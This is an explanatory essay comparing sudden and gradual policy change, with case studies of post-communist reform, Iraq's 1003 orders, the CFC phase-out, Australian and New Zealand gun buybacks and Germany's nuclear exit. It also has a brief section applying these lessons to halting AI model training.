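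Kopsidis and Bromley attribute the growth of towns to coal instead. Only three of the territories became major coal producers by 1900, and the French had ruled two of them, the Rhineland and Mark (the Ruhr). Acemoglu and Cantoni got similar estimates after leaving out Mark, but they still included the Rhineland, which had both coal and 19 years of French rule. However, the amount of coal a territory mines depends on investment as well as geology, so it is partly a result of growth. Kopsidis and Bromley also say that only 5 per cent of Germans lived under the French for more than six years, but their population table gives about 14 per cent.

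Neither side of the dispute over growth compares a sudden reform with a gradual version of the same reform. The original study measures how long the French stayed, not how fast they changed the law. Its comparison group also includes Prussia, which freed its peasants and opened its trades by decree within about four years of its defeat by Napoleon. Both sides also leave out the cost of enforcement, although the French had an army there and paid for it partly by plunder.

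### Eastern Europe and China: four mixtures of fast and slow

After 1989 the communist countries of Europe gave up central planning, and economists argued about how fast they should change. Supporters of "shock therapy", or the "big bang", wanted governments to free prices, open trade, cut subsidies and sell state firms all at once. Gradualists wanted to spread these steps out or take them in a careful order.

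On 1 January 1990 Poland freed most prices, cut subsidies and opened its trade. Prices rose by nearly 80 per cent that month, and output fell for two years before growing again in 1992. Yet Poland took many years to sell its large state firms. Russia freed most prices on 2 January 1992 and began handing out vouchers for shares in state firms later that year, but it held down energy prices and its central bank kept lending to failing firms. Its output fell every year until 1997.

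Hungary began loosening central planning in 1968 and continued gradually until a socialist government imposed sudden austerity in 1995. From the late 1970s, China let farmers, and later factories, sell what they produced beyond a state quota at market prices. Its economy grew rapidly throughout, but *Gradualism and Structural Adjustment in the Chinese Political Economy* (2026) argues that even China combined gradual change with bold measures in chosen areas. None of the four countries reformed at a single speed, so it is hard to separate the effects of fast and gradual reform.

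### Whether the first step helps or blocks the second

The best-known argument for going gradually is that it keeps open the option of turning back. Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland built it on the fact that nobody knew whether the reforms would work. Suppose a package of two reforms has an even chance of being worth 100 to a country and an even chance of failing. Undoing the whole package after a failure would cost 60, while undoing the first reform alone would cost 10. Going in stages costs 10 in delay and disruption, and the first stage reveals whether the package works. The expected values are:

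- All at once: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20
- In stages: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 − 10 = 35

Staging is better in this example as long as the loss from waiting is less than 0.5 × (60 − 10) = 25. It loses this advantage if the government learns nothing from half a reform, because the government then bears the loss from waiting and still takes the full risk, for a value of 20 − 10 = 10.

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) adds that voters may accept a first step when they would refuse the full package, and that a government should begin with reforms that build support for later ones. Their earlier paper, *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy* (1991), describes how gradualism can also help a government that controls the agenda to pressure voters. The government can get a majority to vote for a plan that harms most of them over time by threatening to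 form a different majority against them in the next round, so gradual reform is not always more democratic.

Waiting for a reform to fail before reversing it is dangerous because the reversal can be very damaging. Some reformers have tried to prevent reversal by making it as damaging as possible, for example by selling state firms so quickly that no later government could take them back. Galiani, Torre and Torrens warn that this is risky, since a reversal may happen anyway and do more harm than the reform did good.

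Hellman (1998) found in *Winners Take All* that the main obstacles to reform came from people who had done well out of the first reforms. This reversed the gradualists' political argument. Most economists had assumed that conditions would get worse before they got better, following a J-curve, and that unemployed workers and pensioners would vote to reverse the reforms. Suppose, for example, that a Russian manager can buy oil at a controlled price of $5 a barrel and sell it abroad for $20. Freeing trade created that $15 profit, and freeing the domestic price would end it. The manager doesn't want communism back, but has a strong reason to block further reform.

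Hellman grouped the post-communist countries by how far they had reformed:

| Extent of reform | Fall in output, 1989 to 1993–94 | Rise in inequality (Gini coefficient), 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 19% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 35% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 43% | 53% |
| Slow | 28% | 30% |

The countries with half-finished reforms did worst on both measures. Voters removed reform governments in six of the eleven countries in the top two groups, but their successors mostly kept the reforms. Between 1989 and 1994 the World Bank's scores for economic liberalisation fell only twice in the whole region, both times slightly. Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997 and still continued its reforms. Sudden reform was unstable in the sense that governments lost office, but the rules were rarely reversed.

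Hellman's table shows how far countries' reforms went, not how fast, though people often cite it in support of speed. Hungary, which openly chose gradual reform, is in the advanced group. Hellman also says that the figures cannot prove cause and effect. They suggest that stopping halfway is harmful, and a gradual plan runs that risk only if someone can stop it.

Whether early winners support or resist further reform probably depends on where their gains come from. A new shopkeeper benefits when the government frees more suppliers and customers, and so supports the next step. The oil manager profits from the difference between the old rules and the new ones, which further reform would remove. Dewatripont and Roland's advice about building support fits gains like the shopkeeper's, and Hellman's warning fits gains like the oil manager's.

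### Speed and output across countries

Even with more than two dozen countries to compare, statistics have not settled the argument about speed, because the countries started from very different positions. Poland had private farms and bordered Germany, whereas Central Asian republics had depended on Soviet subsidies and trade. A favourable start makes rapid reform easier and a deep slump less likely, so a simple comparison will overstate the benefits of speed. China is even harder to compare, because most of its workers were poor farmers who could move into new industries, and its state had not collapsed.

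*Does Reform Work?* (Babetskii and Campos, 2007) collected estimates from 43 studies of reform and growth. A third were significantly positive, a third were significantly negative, and the rest were not significant. Studies that controlled for institutions and starting conditions were less likely to find that reform helped. By contrast, *Decade in transition economies* (Jaroš, 2001) used data on 25 countries and concluded that the effect of starting conditions was probably small and faded with time.

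Babecký and Havránek's (2013) later review of 60 studies found a clearer pattern, in which reform reduced growth in the short run but strongly raised it in the long run. The review covers reform in general, but *Growth in transition countries*, an article in *Economics of Transition*, found the same pattern for speed: faster reform went with lower growth at first and higher growth later. That is the best statistical support for the view that sudden change does more immediate economic harm, though it also suggests that the later gains can justify that harm.

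The order and combination of reforms also mattered. *Reforms and economic growth in transition economies* (Staehr 2003) found that broad reform helped growth, as did freeing markets and selling small firms without deeper changes, but selling large firms without other reforms was harmful. Roland (2001) similarly concluded from the decade that freeing markets and selling state firms may fail where a country lacks adequate institutions, such as courts that enforce contracts. Creating competent courts takes longer than freeing prices, which a government can do in a day.

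Iwasaki and Suzuki (2014), in *Radicalism versus Gradualism*, reviewed 135 contributions to the debate and saw no sign of agreement. One reason they give is that fast and gradual reformers show no clear difference in later economic performance. Only 28 of the 193 authors they reviewed worked in the region.

### Iraq's army and the Baath Party

Unlike Poland, Iraq had a group that lost out from the change of regime and was both armed and shut out of politics. The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led body that governed Iraq after the March 2003 invasion, issued Order 1 on 16 May, four days after its new head, Paul Bremer, reached Baghdad. The order removed the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs and banned them from returning. It also removed all full party members from senior posts in ministries, universities, hospitals and state companies.

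Order 2 followed on 23 May and dissolved the armed forces, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. It backdated the dismissals to 16 April and promised a final payment of an unspecified amount.

In his memoir Bremer put the number of senior Baathists at about 20,000. The political scientist James Pfiffner, in *US Blunders in Iraq* (2010), says 85,000 to 100,000 people lost their jobs under Order 1, including about 40,000 teachers who had joined the party to keep their posts. He counts another 385,000 in the armed forces. Former soldiers protested for weeks, and on 18 June American troops shot two of them dead. Five days later the CPA announced monthly payments for up to 250,000 former soldiers, but not for senior Baathists.

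Bremer has argued that there was no army left to dissolve. The soldiers had gone home in April, looters had stripped their bases, and recalling a force that Saddam had used against Kurds and Shia Muslims might have started a different revolt. He is partly right, but the soldiers could still have been called back. President Bush had approved a plan in March to keep part of the army for reconstruction, and American officers in Baghdad were discussing a recall with Iraqi officers until the order ended the talks.

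Many former officers joined the insurgency, and some later held senior posts in Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized Mosul in 2014. They brought military training, contacts and knowledge of where the weapons were. The American commander had hoped to cut his force to about 30,000 by September 2003, but US troop numbers in Iraq peaked at about 170,000 in late 2007. The CPA had planned a new army of 40,000, but by 2009 Iraq's army and police together had more than 600,000 members. The Americans later paid about 100,000 local guards, many of them former insurgents, around $300 a month each. The stipends for former soldiers in 2003 had mostly been between $50 and $150.

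The two orders did not cause all of this. Looting had already wrecked much of the state before Bremer arrived, the invasion force was too small to guard the arms dumps, and Sunni Arabs were losing political power whatever happened to the army. The worst fighting followed the bombing of a Shia shrine in February 2006. It seems very likely that the United States would have needed fewer troops if it had kept the Iraqi soldiers on its payroll, though no study can show how many fewer.

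Loss of income alone is a weaker explanation than it seems. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), by Eli Berman, Michael Callen, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, found that places in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines with higher unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces. Its data cover whole districts and do not follow dismissed officers, who had lost rank and any prospect of power along with their wages. A permanent ban on public employment would have taken the same things from senior Baathists even if the CPA had phased it in over three years, so that part of the damage came from how strict the order was.

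Japan in 1945 is further evidence that neither speed nor foreign rule alone caused Iraq's insurgency. Under American occupation, Japan disbanded several million soldiers in its home islands within about two months, and no insurgency followed. But the emperor had told his forces to surrender, and Japan's own ministries organised the demobilisation. In Iraq, foreigners issued the decree disbanding the army, with no Iraqi authority behind it and no functioning state to carry it out. Speed probably did most harm there by leaving no time to arrange pay, check individual records or find Iraqi leaders willing to support the decision.

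### From governing a country to regulating a technology

Poland's big bang mostly removed rules, which reduced the burden of enforcement. Once shops could set their own prices, the state no longer needed inspectors to check them. A sudden halt to a technology adds a rule that someone has to police, so the success of rapid liberalisation gives very little evidence about whether a rapid ban would be easy to enforce.

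Iraq is a poor forecast for the opposite reason. An AI company that has to stop training a model can sue, lobby or move abroad, but it has no arms dumps, and its engineers can usually find other work. Iraq is more useful as a lesson in administration. The CPA dismissed people whose help it needed to keep order, and decided on their pay only after they had begun to protest. A regulator that suddenly stops an activity may likewise need help from the engineers who run it, for instance to secure equipment and model weights.

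Hellman's argument applies better to technology rules. The first stage of a rule might require an expensive licence that large firms can afford and newcomers cannot. The large firms would then profit from the first stage and have good reason to oppose a second one that restricted them too. A legislature can reduce this risk by writing the dates of the later stages into the original law, so that opponents have to win a vote to stop them. But fixing the dates gives up some of the flexibility that makes gradual change attractive to Dewatripont and Roland.

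The option to turn back also has a different value when a technology might do lasting harm. In Eastern Europe the worse mistake was a failed reform, and waiting mostly meant more years of a bad economy. With a dangerous technology, waiting could allow damage that no later rule can undo. In the numerical example, that would raise the cost of waiting above 25 and make acting at once the better choice. If the danger turned out to be small, a sudden halt would have given up the technology's benefits for nothing, and a government would usually have to choose before it knew how large the danger was.

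## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Between 1987 and 2010 governments ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs stay in the air for decades, which made waiting dangerous, but governments still phased them out in steps. Their success is the strongest historical case for gradual rules.

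### A schedule that became stricter

The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the treaty as governments agreed it in September 1987. The treaty limited ozone-depleting chemicals without banning any outright. Developed countries had to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent and later 50 per cent of that level. For halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, they accepted only a freeze.

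Because the baseline year, 1986, was already over, companies could not get a bigger allowance by making more, although the treaty made an exception for some factories already under construction. The freeze also came years before the first cut, which limited stockpiling.

In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no good substitute. The treaty gave chemical companies a reason to develop some, and in March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Evidence also showed that damage to the ozone layer was getting worse. *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, a summary from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes how governments responded by tightening the treaty's schedule in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992.

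| Meeting | CFC limit in developed countries (share of 1986 level) | Halon limit |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero from 1994 |

The final phase-out schedule was less gradual than its reputation suggests. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the legal limit on halons went from 100 per cent of the baseline to zero on 1 January 1994, thirteen months after the Copenhagen meeting. The limit on the main CFCs fell by three-quarters on the same day. Two provisions softened the change. Governments could agree to exempt essential uses, and recycled chemicals did not count as new production.

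The voting rules made the schedule easier to speed up than to stop. Under the 1987 text, the 50 per cent cut would happen unless two-thirds of the voting members, accounting for two-thirds of members' consumption, decided otherwise. A two-thirds majority accounting for half of consumption could impose deeper cuts. These would normally bind every member six months after formal notice, so governments could react to new evidence without a new round of ratification.

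### What kept enforcement cheap

Few companies made CFCs. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists only five bulk producers in the United States. The treaty defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could measure it at factories and ports without inspecting anyone's refrigerator. (A few companies likewise make most advanced AI chips.)

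Members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* explains that this kept companies from moving their factories abroad and selling back into member countries. From 1993, exports to non-members also counted against the exporting country's own limit. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member now recorded consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80. The import ban also gave governments a reason to join, and eventually all of them did.

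Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. In London, richer members also agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It opened in 1991 with a three-year budget of $160 million, which rose to $240 million after China and India joined. The fund is a form of compensation, which a sudden ban could also have included.

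A weakness of the delay was that a developing country could raise its later limit by consuming more in 1995 to 1997. The limit depended on the country's average consumption in those years, up to a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person.

The members adopted a formal procedure for breaches in 1992. A government that expected to miss a target could report itself to a committee of other members, which would normally start by recommending technical or financial help. The next steps were cautions and then suspension of rights under the treaty, including the right to trade with other members. The sequence closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012), members had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent by 2011, and most had met most of their targets well ahead of schedule.

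### Smuggling, and Russia's missed deadline

The first wave of smuggling began as rich countries' production bans took effect, in 1995 in the European Union and 1996 in the United States, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. The bans stopped production but not use. Americans with older cars could lawfully keep their air conditioners, but the new refrigerants would not work in them without a conversion. Factories in India and Mexico could still lawfully make the old refrigerant. The exemption for existing equipment and the later deadlines for developing countries helped make the phase-out gradual, but they also created the black market's customers and suppliers.

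Smuggling CFCs into the United States brought large profits. The Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling* reported that CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. Officials believed that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds (about 9,000 tonnes) in 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* put all seizures since 1994 at 1.5 million pounds, or 7.5 per cent of the estimate for 1996 alone. American enforcement eventually led to 662 seizures, 87 convictions and $38 million in fines, according to ACHR News' *Buying, Selling Black Market CFCs*.

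*A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from the European industry body EFCTC, reports that smugglers may have moved up to 38,000 tons a year worldwide in the mid-1990s, equal to a fifth of legal trade. It also cites a 2006 UN estimate that up to 14,000 tonnes a year were being smuggled into developing countries, whose own deadline was approaching. These figures are rough because nobody can count what smugglers get past customs.

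Russia broke the rules openly. In 1995 its government told the other members that it could not stop producing CFCs by January 1996 and asked for more time. The committee treated this as a report of non-compliance and recommended aid, on condition that Russia supplied regular data and restricted its exports. Russia objected to the restrictions, but the members adopted them anyway. Foreign donors later paid Russian factories to close, and production ended in late 2000, almost five years late. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty in 1988 and collapsed three years later. During a long transition, a government can also lose the money and authority it needs to comply.

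### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 makes the bubbles in rigid insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop making it by 2010, and reported production worldwide had been close to zero since 2006. But the amount in the air began to fall more slowly after 2012. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that. It concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 in secret.

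Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration gives revised estimates in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021):

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China |
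|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Most of the CFC-11 in foam stays there for years, so production must have been larger than the rise in emissions. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated that production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Yet China Daily reported that the authorities had found only 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and had seized 84 tonnes, less than 0.5 per cent of the low estimate for a single year.

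EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) identifies foam makers as the likely users of the banned chemical CFC-11. Its investigators obtained evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were making foam with it, and executives described this as common practice. Traders told EIA that CFC-11 was cheaper than the alternatives and worked better. Foam makers and their suppliers both gained from the breach, so neither had a reason to report the other. Like the smugglers in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, they could choose their partners.

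*Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated, is China's own account of its response. Officials inspected 1,172 companies in late 2018 but fined only six, for a total of 1.4 million yuan (roughly $200,000). They also demolished hidden factories, including one behind a seafood workshop that held 145 tons of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. From June 2019 the ministry posted inspectors every day at all 16 plants in China that produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, which were much easier to watch than thousands of foam makers. Chinese chemical companies also offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production, sales or use.

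Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that eastern China's emissions had returned to their earlier level. NOAA says this explains about 60 per cent of the global fall from the elevated years. Existing monitoring stations cannot identify where the rest of the fall occurred. Montzka and colleagues think increased enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably the cause. But inspectors had found very little CFC-11 compared with the amount implied by atmospheric measurements, so fear of being caught may have reduced emissions more than the seizures did.

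China had received money and more than ten extra years to change its factories before the violation began. Gradual tightening had not made compliance habitual there. The treaty also relied on governments to report their own production, and only independent measurements of the air exposed the breach, several years after it began.

### The American aerosol ban of 1978

The United States had acted much faster against one use of CFCs. In 1977, three federal agencies proposed banning CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, and they adopted the ban in March 1978. Companies had to stop making CFCs for these sprays on 15 October 1978, stop filling cans with them on 15 December, and stop shipping the cans between states on 15 April 1979. Shops could sell what they already had, and some medical, aircraft and other essential products were exempt. The industry had some notice and the ban took effect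 in steps, but the whole process took only about thirteen months from adoption.

According to the Federal Register (1993), sprays accounted for over half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and the ban cut that use by about 95 per cent. On those figures, it removed nearly half of total US consumption (0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475). People had little reason to smuggle CFC hairspray because hydrocarbon propellants were cheap and widely available. CPSC, the US consumer safety agency, said when the ban was proposed that most other kinds of aerosol already used different propellants. Many consumers had also turned against CFC sprays before any law banned them.

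The ban did not cover refrigerators, foam or solvents, where CFCs were harder to replace. By the mid-1980s, growth in those uses had pushed world consumption back to around its 1974 level.

### Gradual steps, substitutes or few producers?

In these cases, evasion was tied much more closely to the cost of obeying than to the amount of notice. American spray makers had about a year to change and mostly obeyed, because the substitute was cheap. American motorists had years of warning, but converting an old air conditioner was expensive, and smugglers supplied them with the old refrigerant. Chinese foam makers had the longest notice and their industry received international aid, yet some went back to the banned chemical because it saved them money.

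Concentrated production made enforcement easier, because a regulator can watch five American producers or 16 Chinese plants under either a sudden ban or a gradual one. When production moved to small hidden workshops, the long phase-out schedule did not help inspectors find them.

However, substitutes became available partly because the schedule allowed time to develop them. An immediate ban on all CFCs in 1987 would have left car makers without a tested refrigerant and hospitals without some of their usual equipment, giving many people good reason to cheat. A ban set to take effect nine years later might have given chemical companies the same time to prepare, but governments were not willing to promise a total ban in 1987, and companies might not have believed them. The modest first step got the treaty signed and gained it support from companies that then invested in substitutes.

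Phasing the chemicals out gradually probably lowered the cost of adjustment and made agreement possible. The small number of producers, the trade limits and the eventual price of substitutes did more than the gradual schedule to keep the enforcement burden low.

### The chemicals released in the meantime

The delay put more CFCs into the air. Montzka and colleagues estimate that emissions of CFC-11 alone peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and fell steadily to about 54,000 by 2002. If emissions fell evenly over 15 years, they totalled around 3 million tonnes ((350,000 + 54,000) ÷ 2 × 15). An immediate halt would have prevented only part of these emissions, because much of the gas leaked from existing foam and equipment. In 2008 such products still held about 1.4 million tonnes.

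Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), among the first substitutes for CFCs, also damage the ozone layer, though less, and needed their own phase-out. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), also among the first substitutes, do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them. Some ozone-depleting emissions continue because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of that exemption. The exemption is a gap in what the treaty covers, and it would have weakened a sudden ban just as much.

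The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual weather, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Past emissions still matter because CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 57.5 years on average. More than half of the CFC-11 released in 1990 was still there in 2026 (e^(−36/57.5) ≈ 0.53).

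## Taking away a lawful technology: guns in Australia and New Zealand, reactors in Germany

The treaty on CFCs stopped factories from making the chemicals but let people keep the refrigerators and cars that contained them. Governments sometimes go further and take away things people bought lawfully. Australia did this with rapid-fire guns in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019, each soon after a massacre, and both paid the owners. Germany closed its nuclear reactors, first under a slow plan their owners had accepted and then, in March 2011, within days.

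### Paying people to obey

Becker's formula shows how payment can do some of the work of policing. Suppose a rifle is worth v to its owner, and the government bans it. The chance of punishment for keeping it is p, and the penalty is f. If the government pays c for the rifle, an owner who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk will hand it in when:

c + p × f > v

Each dollar of compensation therefore replaces a dollar of expected penalty. If a rifle is worth $600 and the penalty for keeping it is $5,000, an owner who gets no compensation will obey only if the chance of punishment is above 12 per cent (600 ÷ 5,000). A payment of $500 lowers that threshold to 2 per cent (100 ÷ 5,000). The police could hardly reach 12 per cent without searching a great many homes.

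One drawback of payment is that the government also pays people who would have obeyed for nothing. A market price won't persuade someone who values the gun as an heirloom or needs it for robbery. People who expect compensation also have less reason to avoid buying things that the law may soon ban, which is the objection to relief that Hasen reported. In *Australia*, a study of the 1996 buyback, Reuter and Mouzos (2003) add that a buyback people expect to recur works like a guaranteed minimum price for guns.

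### Australia after Port Arthur

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, ministers from every Australian government agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to license owners and register guns nationwide. Ministers had already discussed most of these measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without agreeing on them, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997).

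Owners had much more time to comply than the politicians had taken to act. In most states they could hand in banned guns for payment between 1 October 1996 and 30 September 1997, so those who waited until the end had nearly 17 months' notice. The price list used values from March 1996, before the massacre. As with the 1986 baseline for CFCs, the early date kept a rush to buy from pushing up the payments. The government also agreed to stop imports of the banned types.

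The federal government raised about A$500 million through a one-off addition of 0.2 per cent to the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps pay for public health care. It spent about A$304 million on compensation for some 640,000 guns, or roughly A$475 each. It also paid the states about A$57 million to set up, promote and run the scheme, or about A$89 per gun.

The states had only about four months to prepare, and the haste led to mistakes. Federal officials told them they could also claim for weapons that had been illegal for years, although the law did not allow it. The Northern Territory paid about A$440,000 for 23 aircraft cannon from the Second World War, nearly A$20,000 each, while Queensland was paying about A$2,500. The audit office found at least A$7.5 million of payments outside the law, only about 2.5 per cent of the compensation, and parliament had to pass a second act to cover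 them.

Nobody knows how many banned guns stayed in people's homes, because some states had no register. The states' own guesses added up to 1.5 million affected guns, which would mean that only 43 per cent were handed in. A telephone survey in mid-1997 suggested higher compliance. About 27 per cent of people who had owned a banned gun still had one, with three months left to hand it in. But the survey also implied that about 500,000 adults had got rid of a gun because of the new laws, when the authorities had received only about 450,000 banned guns, so some people may have overstated their compliance.

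Reuter and Mouzos report estimates of between 40 and 80 per cent for the share of banned guns surrendered. The Tasmanian police put their state's share at 90 per cent, while New South Wales and Queensland, where the shooters' lobby was stronger, may have reached only 50 per cent. All these states had much the same ban, buyback prices and timetable, so the speed of the ban cannot explain the gap. Differences in local support for the law are a more likely reason.

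Victoria had better records. It had registered 220,000 guns of the newly banned types, and owners handed in about 210,000, a fifth of them unregistered. Owners therefore handed in about three-quarters of the registered guns (0.8 × 210,000 ÷ 220,000 ≈ 0.76), along with some 42,000 unregistered ones. The threat of punishment alone would probably not have brought in those 42,000, because the police did not know who owned them.

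The authorities did little to pursue the rest. Possession of a banned gun in New South Wales carried up to 14 years in prison, but the state didn't create its first specialist unit for illegal guns until September 1999. The unit arrested 28 people on firearms charges in its first 18 months. Of 284 people convicted in the state whose main offence was the lesser one of having a gun without a licence, only 11 went to prison. Most were fined, an average of A$439. The government had got most of its compliance by paying people for their guns, and it relied on further amnesties to get more.

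The ban has lasted. Gun policy researcher Philip Alpers says in the University of Sydney's *3 facts about gun laws in Australia* (2017) that the most important provisions remained largely intact, although no state fully complied with the 1996 agreement. The governments left the national register for later, and the programme to build it began only in July 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Here, the part of the reform that governments carried out quickly proved more durable than the part they postponed.

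### New Zealand and the missing register

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later New Zealand's government reclassified most semi-automatic guns by order, which stopped ordinary licence holders from buying them while parliament prepared a ban. Parliament passed the ban on 11 April. Owners could hand in their guns for payment from mid-July until 20 December, and after that they risked up to five years in prison for keeping them.

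*Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*, by New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, describes how much work this took. The police held 605 collection events in community halls and stadiums, usually with at least 25 staff and contractors at each, or about 15,000 shifts in total. A machine bent each gun in three places in front of its former owner's neighbours, and armed officers patrolled the car park. There was hardly any conflict, with no arrests for disorder at the events and 18 formal complaints from more than 36,000 transactions.

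1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020) reported that the government had set aside NZ$150 million for compensation and had paid out NZ$102 million by the closing date. Newstalk ZB's *Auditor General report shows gun buyback admin costs nearly double estimate* puts the final cost of administration at up to NZ$35 million, against a budget of NZ$18 million. That is about one dollar of administration for every three of compensation, compared with one for every five in Australia.

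New Zealand had licensed gun owners but had not registered most of their guns, so before the scheme the police could only estimate the number of newly banned guns at between 54,910 and 240,000. By February 2020 owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns. Compliance was therefore somewhere between 26 per cent (61,332 ÷ 240,000) and an impossible 112 per cent (61,332 ÷ 54,910). The Auditor-General concluded that there was no way to tell how far people had complied.

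This uncertainty had political consequences. The Council of Licenced Firearms Owners' *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims* called the scheme an abject failure that had recovered as little as a quarter of eligible guns. That figure depends on the highest estimate of how many there were, but the police could not disprove it.

The police did have records of one type of gun, military-style semi-automatics, which already needed a special endorsement on the owner's licence. Of 15,037 on record, owners had handed in 10,009, and another 4,211 were going through dealers' claims, valuations or applications to keep them. That left 817, about 5 per cent, for the police to trace one by one. The ban and its timetable were the same for these guns as for the others. A register raises p in the formula above because owners know that the police can come and ask. With a register, the government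 also knows when to stop looking. New Zealand opened a general gun register in 2023.

### The buyback after Bondi

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The federal government announced a new national buyback five days later, and New South Wales passed stricter gun laws on 24 December. These limit most recreational hunters to four guns and most farmers and sport shooters to ten.

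Unlike in 1996, the states did not all agree. The federal government had proposed that they pass new laws by 1 July 2026, but SBS News' *Gun buyback deadline expires with most states still refusing to sign on* (2026) reported that most were still refusing. Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory declined to join, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings*. One reason may be that the federal government asked the states to pay half the cost of the buyback, whereas in 1996 it paid for all of it.

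By December 2026 only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined. The New South Wales scheme opened on 2 November. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reported that owners had handed in 1,949 guns and applied to surrender another 8,946. Together these are about 4 per cent of the 274,000 guns the state government expects its laws to affect. Only six police stations took guns in the first month, so these early figures are a poor guide to the final total.

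The design also gives owners a reason to wait. The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* says the new limits are not yet in force and have no start date. For now, nobody faces a penalty for keeping extra guns (p × f = 0), so the payment is the only incentive to sell. It is between A$450 and A$1,000 for most guns, which some farmers call too low. Berliner Zeitung's *Waffenrückkauf in Australien* adds that the opposition leader has promised to scrap the limits for farmers and sport shooters if she wins the next state election, due in March 2027, so an owner who sells now could regret it within months.

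Western Australia had already taken a slower route, running six voluntary buybacks between February 2024 and January 2026 alongside a new gun law. Owners and dealers surrendered 83,764 guns, and gun ownership fell by 24 per cent in two years, according to the WA Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*. New South Wales hopes to remove about the same share of its registered guns in one year. Because it has a register, it will be able to count the ones that are missing.

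### Germany's slow exit, extension and sudden halt

Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies in June 2000 to end nuclear power, and parliament put the deal into law in 2002. The law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years, but set no closing dates. Companies could transfer allowances, usually from older reactors to newer ones. The last reactor would probably have closed in the early 2020s. The companies accepted this without compensation, in return for the government's promise to let them run the reactors undisturbed until then.

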